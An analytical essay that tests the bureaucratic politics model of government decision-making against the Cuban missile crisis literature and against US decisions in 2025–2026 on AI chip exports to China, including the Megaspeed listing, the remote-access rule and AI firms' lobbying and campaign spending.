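# Limits of the bureaucratic politics model for explaining government AI decisions

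## The bureaucratic politics model and what it would have to predict

The bureaucratic politics model explains a government's action as the result of bargaining among officials who hold different posts, answer for different agencies and have unequal power. The action need not be what any one of them would have chosen. The political scientist Graham Allison set out the model in a 1969 article and a 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*, both about the Cuban missile crisis. The model has since become a standard way of explaining foreign and defence policy.

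Government decisions about artificial intelligence seem well suited to the bureaucratic politics model. In the United States, for example, several departments, the White House staff and Congress all help decide which advanced chips American firms may sell abroad. The model might explain such decisions, or it might only supply terms for describing them afterward. That depends on what the model rules out, which scholars have debated for more than fifty years.

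### Three explanations of one blockade

In October 1962, American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy gathered a group of advisers, known as the ExCom, who argued over the response for most of a week. Kennedy then ordered a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Allison (1969), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, explained the blockade three times, each from different assumptions.

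The rational actor model (Model I) treats the United States as one person choosing the best means to an end. It explains the blockade as the option that kept further missiles out, showed firmness and left harsher measures in reserve. The organizational process model (Model II) treats government action as the result of agencies following their routines. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred an air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force worked from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, and its manuals listed the missiles as "mobile", so its commander would promise no more than 90 percent success. A later check found that moving the missiles took six days, but by then Kennedy had settled on the blockade.

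The bureaucratic politics model (Model III) explains the decision by the views and influence of the president's individual advisers. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, feared nuclear war and backed the blockade once he saw that the president insisted on a strong response. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, objected to a surprise attack on moral grounds, and Theodore Sorensen, the president's counsel, joined them. The military chiefs and the director of the CIA wanted the air strike, but the president trusted them less. Allison argues that the blockade won because this coalition formed behind it, and that the Air Force's mistaken estimate also helped.

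Allison calls the actors in this model "players in positions", meaning people whose posts determine much of what they may and must do. A Secretary of State advises the president, negotiates abroad, defends the administration before Congress and leads a department whose staff expect support. These duties conflict, and how a secretary resolves the conflict depends partly on temperament and on commitments made before the appointment. The players meet through action channels, the regular routes by which a government makes and carries out a particular type of decision. A channel determines who takes part, when they join, and whose department does the work afterwards. For instance, weapons purchases go through the annual budget, which involves different players from those who meet in a crisis.

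In the bureaucratic politics model, a government decision is often a resultant, a term from mechanics. When forces pull a body in different directions, it can move in a direction that differs from all of them. Allison accepts that one group sometimes wins outright, but he thinks the outcome more often differs from what anyone intended.

The model's most famous proposition is the seat prediction, "where you stand depends on where you sit". Allison claimed it was highly reliable for large classes of issues, naming budgets and procurement. He illustrated it with a quarrel over the B-36 bomber, which an admiral called a bad gamble and the civilian head of the Air Force praised for its reach. Elsewhere he expected the "baggage" people bring to a post to filter the post's effect.

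### The president, and other objections

The earliest critics thought that Allison had overlooked the president's role. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, pointed out that presidents pick the heads of the departments, decide who gets a hearing and can move a task from one agency to another. Their appointees tend to share their outlook, and a president can dismiss those who do not. Krasner granted that agencies sometimes make policy by themselves, but only where the president is not paying attention, and what a president attends to reflects the president's own values. Robert Art made a related point in a 1973 critique, which Bendor and Hammond (1992) quote at length in *Rethinking Allison's Models*. Art observed that when American leaders decided to intervene in Korea and in the Dominican Republic, the senior officials agreed that force was necessary, so they had little to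 bargain about.

Even the missile crisis poorly fits the prediction that officials' posts determine their positions. The military chiefs did call for force, but the Secretary of Defense was initially among the advisers least inclined to use it. Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State who argued for the air strike, had no department to defend. Robert Kennedy and Sorensen were loyal first to the president. Krasner adds that in the Vietnam debates of 1966 and 1967, the Secretary of Defense argued for diplomacy while the Secretary of State defended the military.

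Bendor and Hammond criticised the model's logic, asking why a president would bargain with people he appointed and can dismiss. Bargaining with subordinates weakens a superior who loses and shows that the organisation has no common goal, so a president has reason to avoid it and often can.

They also separate disagreement over goals from disagreement over means. Officials who share a goal can argue fiercely about how to reach it, but they will usually try to persuade one another with evidence before they start trading concessions. The ExCom's arguments may well have been of this kind. In AI policy, two departments can both want to preserve an American lead and still disagree about whether selling chips to China protects or erodes it, so even a loud dispute between them is not by itself evidence of bureaucratic politics.

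If the blockade was a resultant, Kennedy cannot have intended it, yet in Allison's own narrative, Kennedy and his closest associates favoured it by the time of the decision. Finally, Bendor and Hammond object that the model includes too many factors. Personality, past commitments, debts to social groups, skill, reputation and misunderstanding all count, and Allison does not specify how they combine. That makes it hard to derive a prediction from the model, or to learn much about the model when a prediction fails.

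Allison and Philip Zelikow published a second edition of *Essence of Decision* in 1999. Hoyt (2000), in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process*, found that it added a good deal of history but changed the concepts very little. Allison and Zelikow did, however, reject any deterministic reading of the seat prediction, while maintaining that a post strongly influences its holder. This weaker claim can accommodate McNamara, but it gives an analyst no way to tell beforehand when the post will outweigh everything else. Art had already made that complaint about the first edition.

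Defense.info's *Crisis Management and Decision-Making* treats the blockade, too, as a resultant. It applies the second edition's model to the whole package, a blockade joined to a demand for the missiles' removal under threat of attack, and describes it as a collage of several players' interests. Hoyt, however, emphasizes that Kennedy personally struck out a version that paired the blockade with an offer to negotiate, and ruled for the ultimatum. Even if Kennedy assembled the policy from his advisers' suggestions, he still chose it.

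Hoyt would rescue the model by applying it only where a group makes the decision, no single member can settle the matter, and opinion within the group is split. On this view, the missile crisis was a bad example because the ExCom only advised. This seems right as far as it goes, but anyone using the model would first have to establish that the president could not have decided alone, which is usually the point in dispute in American foreign policy.

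A more modest defence treats the model as a guide to what to look for. Allison wrote that each of his models directs an analyst to particular kinds of evidence, and he admitted that this one demands enormous amounts of information and that many details of the bargaining may be superfluous. He still thought it could improve forecasts. He expected, for example, that arms agreements would come more easily where they spared the power of the major Soviet players. The 1972 treaty on missile defences did let the Soviet Union keep the system it had around Moscow, though many other compromises would have done the same. As advice to a researcher, the model is hard to fault, since it helps to know who drafted the rule, who missed the meeting and who had to carry it out. Krasner conceded that Allison was more convincing on how decisions are carried out than on how leaders choose. Kennedy ordered the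 Navy to draw the blockade line closer to Cuba, and Allison's reconstruction of the ships' positions suggests that the Navy did not do so promptly. But advice about where to look cannot be proved wrong, so it does not establish whether bargaining explains what a government decided.

### What systematic tests have found

Tests of cases other than Allison's own have mostly contradicted the prediction that officials' positions on an issue depend on the offices they hold, though they have found that agencies have some influence under particular conditions. In 1975, Wilfrid Kohl compared several models of the relations between presidents and their subordinates. Bendor and Hammond report that he found bureaucratic politics flourished largely when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preferences about it. Krasner had argued something similar from single cases.

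Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, tested the model on a case that should have favoured it. Naval officers belong to rival communities of aviators, submariners and surface-ship officers. The chief of naval operations, the service's top officer, comes from one of these communities and has a large say in what the Navy buys. If interests and power drive outcomes, aircraft should fare better in Navy purchasing when the chief is an aviator.

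Rhodes used a regression on the 33 annual budgets from fiscal year 1956 to 1988 to test whether the aircraft share of naval procurement varied with the chief's background, allowing for wartime and any long-run trend. The chief's background made no statistically significant difference. The only significant finding was a slow decline in the aircraft share, whoever was in charge. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer, claimed he had corrected a bias towards aviation under his three predecessors. Aircraft averaged 35.5 percent of procurement under those three and 34.5 percent under Zumwalt, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Rhodes argued that changes in officers' ideas about naval power explained the Navy's choices better than their interests did.

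A sample of thirty-three budgets could be too small to detect a small effect, and a study of one service cannot test bargaining between departments. A greater concern for users of the model is that Zumwalt and other insiders sincerely described these budgets as the product of bureaucratic politics, because much of what outsiders know about AI decisions also comes from insiders' accounts.

*Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War* (Monten and Bennett, 2010) found that presidents were most powerful when setting the agenda, when choosing among options and during crises. Bureaucratic politics best explained how mid-level career officials behaved and how the options took shape.

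Declassified records show what advisers told presidents on 61 occasions, from the Eisenhower to the Carter administration, when the United States considered using force. Civilian officials from the Defense Department took the more aggressive line in 30 percent of these cases and State Department officials in 25 percent; in the rest the two did not differ in substance. Under the seat prediction, Defense should have been the more aggressive far more often than State. Advisers' posts failed to predict the policies they recommended in these crises, but did predict the kind of information they gave the president. Automated analysis of their memos and remarks in meetings shows that State Department officials dwelt more on the adversary's domestic politics and resolve. They also hedged more, with words of uncertainty making up about 5.6 percent of their text, against 5.0 percent for other agencies.

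If that is how agencies matter, a leader who shuts one out loses knowledge. Tyler Jost's *Leaders, Bureaucracy, and Miscalculation in International Crisis*, which uses data from around the world for 1946 to 2015, similarly finds that governments whose institutions bring officials into the leader's decisions tend to do better in crises. But all this evidence about advisers comes from moments when the leader was paying attention. Most decisions about AI are slower and duller, and the seat prediction may be more accurate for them.

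### Choosing the weights afterwards

An invented example shows how easily the model can fit a result it did not predict. Suppose a government has to decide how strict to make a rule on AI, from 0 (no restriction) to 100 (a complete ban). The president wants 20, one department wants 80 and another wants 10. If the president decides alone, the rule is set at 20. If all three bargain with equal weight and the outcome is the average of their positions, it is set at (20 + 80 + 10) / 3, or about 37. Both figures are forecasts that could prove wrong.

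Now let the analyst wait for the outcome and assign the weights afterwards. Write *p* for the president's weight, *a* for the strict department's and *b* for the lax one's, with none below zero and all three adding up to one. The outcome is then

20*p* + 80*a* + 10*b*

and by varying the weights the analyst can produce any number from 10 to 80. A rule at 50 means that the president and the strict department met halfway. A rule at 15 means that the president met the lax department halfway. Even a rule at exactly 20 has an explanation in which the president counts for nothing, since one-seventh of the weight on the strict department and six-sevenths on the lax one also gives 20. Add a group of firms that wants 0 and a bloc of legislators that wants 95, and the range runs from 0 to 95.

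This is retrofitting, and it also happens in real cases. Rhodes noticed that submariners had led the Navy almost only when Admiral Hyman Rickover, a powerful champion of submarines, was absent. A believer in the model could therefore have explained any trend in submarine spending by pointing to either the Navy's chief or Rickover.

Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the weights beforehand, based on earlier cases or formal powers, and then comparing the prediction errors. If the hypothetical rule ends up at 25, the presidential choice prediction is off by 5 and the equal bargaining prediction by about 12.

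Bendor and Hammond suggest a simpler model that would make this easier, built on authority, expertise and outside political support. The president starts with the authority. Subordinates gain leverage when they have allies elsewhere, above all in Congress, who can damage the president politically over a decision, and when the president lacks allies strong enough to offset them. Expertise helps subordinates influence whether the president learns of a problem and what advice the president hears, and it gives them leverage in how they carry out the decision. They normally use it quietly rather than to bargain, because openly seeking a deal would alert the president that they were holding something back. A president with several independent sources of information can reduce this influence. In AI policy, some of those sources are in the firms, which hold much of the technical knowledge. An analyst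 can estimate authority, expertise and outside support before a decision, but not metabolism, one of the factors Allison mentions.

### A forecast for AI

Andrew Imbrie, a former State Department official then at Georgetown University, brought the model to AI in War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (2019). He took Bendor and Hammond's criticisms as given and asked when agency politics matters, proposing four conditions:

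- It matters less in a crisis, when agencies defer to the president, and more in quiet periods.
- It matters more while officials are drawing up options and carrying out decisions than when leaders set the agenda or pick an option.
- It matters more where career employees make the decisions than where political appointees do.
- It matters less over the use of force and more over dividing scarce resources.

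In 2019 AI seemed to meet all of these conditions. No government faced an immediate AI crisis. About twenty countries had published strategies, so the work had moved on to working out and implementing the details, and the hardest question was how to divide limited money. Most leaders also knew little about machine learning. Imbrie therefore expected career civil servants and experts inside the bureaucracies to play the main role in deciding how the technology would develop, for what purposes and under what safety rules. He also expected turf battles, and cited the US Navy's decision not to turn the experimental X-47B drone into a regular programme as an early example of an organisation resisting a disruptive technology. He thought China would have similar battles among its ministries and state-owned arms makers.

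Imbrie wrote before the main decisions, so he could not have fitted his forecast to them, but the forecast has three weaknesses. A leader who does not understand machine learning needs an expert, but that expert could be a political appointee or a company executive rather than a civil servant. The conditions can also lapse without any agency acting, as soon as a president takes a personal interest in AI. Finally, Imbrie forecasts who will have influence but says little about what they will want, so his forecast alone is not enough to predict whether a rule will be strict or lax.

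For a decision about AI, then, the model has three tests to pass.

- **Did positions follow seats?** The analyst has to work out an agency's expected position from its mission before looking at what its head said. Otherwise almost any stance will match some departmental interest.
- **Was the outcome one that nobody chose?** Answering this takes evidence of what the main participants wanted at the start. A compromise does not count if it is also what the president wanted.
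- **Would knowing the agencies' bargaining have forecast the outcome better than knowing the president's wishes, or the firms'?** This is the hardest of the three to pass. Departments can disagree in public and produce a muddled rule, and the president's own statements may still have been the better guide to it.

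## Chip exports to China: agencies, the president and Chinese retaliation

US controls on AI chip sales to China should suit the bureaucratic politics model better than any other AI decision. Several departments share the work, two cabinet secretaries quarreled publicly over the controls in 2026, and insiders described their meetings to reporters within days. If the model fails its three tests here, it is unlikely to pass them where fewer agencies take part and outsiders know less.

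### Who writes the rules and who approves them

The action channel runs mainly through the Commerce Department. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drafts, publishes and enforces the rules on which chips need an export licence. BIS also publishes the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods.

An interagency committee decides which companies go on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, the State, Defense and Energy departments are members, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. The Federal Register's *additions and revisions of entities to the entity list* (2024) describes this membership under President Biden, and the Register repeated the description in September 2025 under President Trump. The committee can add a company by majority vote, so the other members can in principle outvote Commerce. But a listing has no effect until BIS,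 which is part of Commerce, publishes it.

### From the first controls to the H200

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. BIS expanded the controls over the next two years. In January 2025, at the end of Biden's term, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide tiered licensing system for AI chips. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, under Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026).

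Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had developed a weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H20, to stay within the American limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, which stopped the sales. In July it let them resume. That December Trump approved sales of the H200, an older chip but far stronger than the H20, in return for a 25 percent payment to the government.

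### The dispute of 2026

The dispute centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia processors. Its accusers say it passed some of them to blacklisted Chinese buyers, but Megaspeed strongly denies this. White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act against the company since the autumn of 2025, according to unnamed sources in Curi and Caputo's *Scoop* (2026), a report for the news site Axios.

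Later on 11 November 2026, the same two reporters published a fuller account, Caputo and Curi's *Scoop* (2026), based on six unnamed high-level sources, some of whom had heard the discussions and others of whom had been briefed on them. According to this account, Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion three times, in May, in August and on 5 November.

In May, Trump and several officials received a highly classified memo warning about the relationship between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Alice Huang, a Megaspeed employee whom American intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent. (The two are not related.) At a later meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence pressed Lutnick and his undersecretary, Jeffrey Kessler, to act, but both refused. Trump's approval in August did not lead to action either.

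On 5 November, with the affair about to become public, Bessent confronted Lutnick in the Situation Room. The Defense Secretary, the Trade Representative and Marco Rubio, both Secretary of State and National Security Adviser, sided with Bessent. Lutnick said he needed to check with the president, so the group went to the Oval Office that afternoon. Trump telephoned Elon Musk, who supported the controls, while Lutnick warned that they would start a trade war. Trump told them to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to develop some options and come back.

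A Commerce Department spokesperson called the account of the Situation Room confrontation "false" and said the two secretaries had no such conversation. The spokesperson would not immediately comment on the other allegations.

On 13 November Bessent told CNBC on the record that the Treasury, the Defense Department, the Trade Representative's office and the State Department had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). That confirms the split between departments, though Bessent did not say that Trump had ordered anything. The accounts of Trump's three approvals, the scene in the Oval Office and Lutnick's words there all come from unnamed sources, some openly hostile to Lutnick. The Washington Post separately reported that Trump had directed Lutnick to pursue restrictions and that Lutnick resisted. The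 Federal Register confirms that by November 2026 Commerce had added no company to the Entity List for more than a year.

Huang resigned on 12 November. Three days later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on remote access to chips, which it described as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre that they know provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

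The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned.

On 16 November, the morning after the announcement, Trump told reporters that he understood "both sides" and would make a decision, according to *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026). The rule still took effect on 19 November. On 23 November Commerce filed another rule, which added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List with a presumption that BIS will deny them licences (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026).

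### Officials' posts did not predict their positions

The Defense Department favoured restriction, as its mission would predict. The Trade Representative, who negotiates access to foreign markets, and Bessent, who had led the trade talks with Beijing, also pushed for the crackdown, although their roles would predict caution. Rubio's position is harder to predict this way because he held two posts, one responsible for maintaining relations with other countries and the other for coordinating national security.

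The Commerce Department promotes American exports, but its bureau BIS restricts them, so an analyst could attribute almost any position Commerce took to its mission. Its secretaries have taken opposite positions. Gina Raimondo, who led Commerce under Biden, warned chip companies in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip to get around the limits and it still enabled AI, she would control it the next day. In July 2025 Lutnick argued for selling chips to China so that programmers there would "get addicted to the American technology stack". *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"* (Croucher, 2026) contrasts this remark with Bessent's wish to cut China off.

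The restrictive rules of the Biden years are weaker evidence than Raimondo's warning, because the White House also wanted them and BIS might have published them whatever the commerce secretary thought. Still, the commerce secretary's position reversed although the post stayed the same. Krasner's point that presidents appoint people who share their outlook explains this more easily than the prediction that officials' positions depend on their posts.

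Bessent's position is also hard to derive from his post. In July 2025 he defended the return of H20 sales and called the chip a bargaining tool in the trade talks. A year later, in the same post, he led the push for restrictions. He may have been consistent, since openly licensing a weak chip is different from tolerating the diversion of strong ones. If so, his view of the chips explains his position, and his department adds little to the explanation.

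Personal rivalry may have contributed. Lutnick and Bessent both wanted to be Treasury Secretary and lobbied for the post for about two weeks before Trump chose Bessent. If officials' positions depended on the posts they held, Lutnick would have pressed for the crackdown as Treasury Secretary and Bessent would have stalled it as Commerce Secretary, but nothing in the record makes that likely.

### The same rivalry before and after

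The remote-access rule was not a resultant, because officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wanted tighter controls, wrote them and got them. American chip policy as a whole is a better candidate. By late November it combined approved sales of H200s to China with new limits on renting such chips to Chinese companies abroad. Neither camp would have designed that combination, because Bessent's wanted to deny China the technology and Lutnick's wanted to make China depend on it.

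Trump, however, may have wanted a policy like this, with something in it for each camp. He described the dispute as one between not insulting China and going "down and dirty", and said that neither view was wrong or right. Without evidence of what he wanted at the outset, we can't tell whether the policy was a resultant or a presidential compromise.

The model's main weakness here is that it can explain both the delay and the rule. During the delay, an analyst could say that Commerce prevailed because it drafts and publishes the rules. Once the rule appeared, the same analyst could say that the Treasury, the State Department and the Defense Department prevailed because they outnumbered Commerce. But the agencies involved, their formal powers and their positions were much the same in October as in mid-November, so their rivalry cannot by itself explain why the outcome changed.

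The three reported approvals allow a crude comparison of forecasts. Always predicting that Commerce would block action would have been right in May and August and wrong in November. Predicting from Trump's approval, or from a count of departments, would have been right only in November. Commerce's control of the drafting was therefore the better guide to whether an order took effect. But three cases are too few to settle much, especially since the reports of the approvals rely on unnamed sources, and nobody is known to have predicted beforehand that Commerce would win.

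Bendor and Hammond's simpler version of the model does better because it predicts when a subordinate's leverage should change. They expected subordinates to gain leverage from allies who can hurt the president politically. In November the scandal temporarily deprived Lutnick's side of its most valuable ally, Huang, and brought Bessent's side vocal support from lawmakers, several of whom called for tougher controls. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. On this account, an event outside the bargaining shifted the balance. If an official leaked the memo to force the issue, the event was itself a bureaucratic manoeuvre, but no one has shown who disclosed the memo.

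### Trump and Huang

The claim that Commerce defied the president holds only if Trump's wishes stayed the same between one approval and the next, and they may have changed. One official told Caputo and Curi that Lutnick had previously met Trump alone to try to change his mind about the export limits. If Lutnick succeeded, Commerce did what the president wanted at the time, and Trump's wishes explain the delay as well as the rule.

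Trump's later conduct is consistent with this. He did not dismiss Lutnick, and he took both secretaries with him to Asia the day after the rule came out. A president would ordinarily respond if a subordinate had ignored his orders twice. Alternatively, Trump may have approved action when his advisers raised the matter and then turned to other things, which would fit Kohl's finding that bureaucratic politics flourishes where presidents are inattentive or undecided.

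Trump's preferences predict the larger decisions better than the agencies' positions do. He announced the H200 sales himself, and he has been more relaxed about exports to China than most of his national security officials. An observer who knew only his views would have correctly predicted the loosening of export controls in 2025.

Huang helped form those preferences. He met Trump at the White House shortly before the H20 reversal in July 2025. According to Caputo and Curi, he largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling China weaker chips was good for national security, because it would keep China dependent and discourage it from developing its own chips. He made the same argument in a podcast interview in April 2026. A photograph in BNN Bloomberg's *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026) shows Trump presenting him with the National Medal of Science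 on 8 October 2026, five months after the memo about him reached the president.

This makes it difficult to credit Lutnick's position to his department. He held out against four colleagues with an argument that a chief executive had also made to the president, so he may have been speaking for Commerce, for the company or for himself. The New York Times reported that Kessler stopped an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened, which suggests company influence but does not show that the intervention decided the matter.

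Huang's fortunes also only partly match the changes in policy. The loosening came while Trump was listening to him, and the rule came three days after he resigned. But Trump remained sympathetic, saying that Huang's return "certainly isn't a bad idea", and NPR reported that Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, with Trump claiming credit. Commerce filed the listing of Megaspeed the same day, so Huang's return to favour did not prevent it.

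### Pressure from Beijing

Another possible explanation is pressure from China. China produces most of the world's refined rare earths, metals used in the magnets in cars, electronics and weapons. If Beijing can halt American factories by withholding these metals, any administration might ease its chip controls, whoever runs the Commerce Department. If this explanation is right, we would expect the United States to make concessions after China restricts exports, and to avoid new controls while a truce holds.

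AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) supplies most of the Chinese dates below.

| Date | Chinese measures and summits | American decisions |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | First rare-earth controls | Licence requirement stops H20 sales |
| July 2025 | Rare-earth shipments recovering under a trade deal | H20 sales resume |
| September 2025 | None | BIS extends Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries of listed firms |
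| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls, then a Trump-Xi summit in South Korea | None |
| November 2025 | One-year pause in the new controls | One-year suspension of the subsidiaries rule |
| December 2025 | Pause in force | Trump approves H200 sales |
| May to September 2026 | Pause in force; Xi at the White House in September | Trump reportedly approves action on diversion twice, without result |
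| 9 November 2026 | Pause extended to 10 January 2027 | None |
| 15 to 19 November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures, then a summit in Shenzhen | Remote-access rule |
| 23 and 24 November 2026 | Suspension of a ban on other metals extended to 27 January 2027 | Megaspeed listed |

Chinese retaliation fits the events of autumn 2025 best as an explanation. BIS tightened a rule, China widened its controls within two weeks, and both governments then suspended these measures. The explanation also fits the H20 reversal. Lutnick said at the time that the administration had put the chip into the trade deal with the magnets, and Bessent gave much the same account. The two were rivals from different departments but agreed on the reason for the reversal, so bargaining between their departments probably did not produce it.

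Chinese pressure explains the H200 approval less well. Nvidia told investors that Beijing restricted purchases of the H200s Washington had approved, and sales of these chips made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in its most recently reported quarter. Beijing had little reason to press for a concession that it then discouraged its own companies from using. Huang's argument and Trump's interest in the 25 percent seem more likely causes.

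The remote-access rule contradicts the simple version of this explanation. China still had its leverage, and the truce had less than two months left, but the United States tightened its controls anyway, days before Trump met Xi for the third time that year. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry vowed countermeasures if the United States enforced the rule. A week later, the ministry instead extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). The extension lasts only two months, so China may still retaliate.

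Chinese pressure also had to persuade someone in the administration before it could affect the decision. In the Oval Office, Lutnick reportedly argued that new controls would start a trade war, and the others answered that China was already doing what he feared. Because the two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same threat, external pressure did not determine which would win, although it narrowed the choice and gave Lutnick his best argument.

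Beijing seems to see this similarly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Chinese officials think divisions inside the administration helped drive the latest curbs, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). She thinks this gives them a reason to cultivate Trump, whom she called "Xi's best option". That strategy makes sense only if the president can stop restrictions that agencies initiate.

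### Delay, drafting and enforcement

Bargaining between agencies explains the 2026 delay better than it explains the direction of policy. Several departments wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List, and a majority of the committee could have put it there, but the company stayed off the list for months while the department that chairs the committee was opposed. Neither a count of departments nor an analysis of the national interest would explain this. Trump's indecision probably contributed, but an undecided president leaves things as they are, which favoured the department that opposed the listing.

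The same is true of the drafting. Bessent complained about who was drafting the text, and his side won by writing it themselves. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, took the unusual credit line in the BIS announcement as a sign that Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line". Krasner observed that presidents can move a task from one agency to another, and that applies here, though it is unclear whether Trump moved this one personally or his staff did so based on his approval.

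The Commerce Department is again responsible for enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the five that now need licences, after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

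This allows a forecast before the outcome is known. If the agency in charge matters most, Commerce under Lutnick should add few countries or none and treat existing data centres leniently, even if Trump and the other departments keep asking for more. If the president matters most, enforcement should loosen and tighten as his dealings with Xi change, including the talks on extending the truce beyond 10 January.

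## Influence from AI and chip firms

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang reportedly shaped Trump's views on chip exports. If company executives have as much influence over other AI decisions, firms drive policy more than agencies do, and an analyst who studies only the agencies will miss the cause.

Firms can influence a government by spending on lobbying and elections, exchanging staff with it, proposing policies, and controlling knowledge that officials need. In each case, it is much easier to show that firms tried to influence a decision than that they changed it.

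### Studies of regulatory capture

Critics of the industry often call its influence regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence. Both conditions are necessary because a bad policy may have nothing to do with firms, and firms sometimes give officials good advice.

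In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI models. Experts named agenda-setting (influence over which questions policymakers take up) as a way firms influence policy in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Most worried that firms would get weak rules or none, but most did not think that firms had already captured American AI policy. These are informed impressions from before Trump's second term, so they are weak evidence about the decisions made since.

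Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched 100 news articles for 27 tactics of regulatory capture and counted 249 instances (*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, 2026). They drew 25 of the articles from a collection that researchers had assembled on the subject. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second, so the count depends heavily on which articles the researchers chose.

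Two annotators labelled each article separately. They initially picked exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then resolved their differences by discussion. Some of the most common tactics, such as disregarding copyright or privacy law, can do harm without changing any policy. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, one of the researchers says they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

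### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Washington watchdog POGO. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology firm (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of the year, roughly their usual amounts, according to a Financial Times report summarised in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

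Much of this money has little to do with AI. In *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, Rishi Dinesh, a student at Georgetown University, checked the bills that eight leading companies lobbied on in 2024. Only 84 of the 401 bills mentioned AI, algorithms or deepfakes in their titles.

The filings also leave out most of what an analyst would need to trace the effect of lobbying. One from late 2024 shows that Microsoft paid a lobbying firm $60,000 for work on AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, surveillance and other subjects. The blogger cainhillier points out in *Feeling the Elephant* that it doesn't show which subjects took up the time, or which legislators and staff the lobbyists met. A company also doesn't have to register an executive as a lobbyist if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of that person's time. Huang's conversations with Trump may therefore have mattered more than anything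 in Nvidia's filings.

Lobbying spending is a poor guide to success. Between 2020 and the summer of 2025, by Dinesh's figures, Nvidia spent $2.2 million on federal lobbying and Meta spent $90.9 million, about forty times as much. In July 2025, Nvidia won back its H20 sales to China. Its lobbying spending that year was running 388 percent above the previous year's, according to figures from the campaign group Issue One that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished. The increase may have helped, but the total was still small beside what Meta and Google spent.

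Campaign money is easier to follow. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Most of the money came from two opposing networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. Its largest donors include venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

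The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten an opponent, but it did not clearly gain a friendlier member of Congress.

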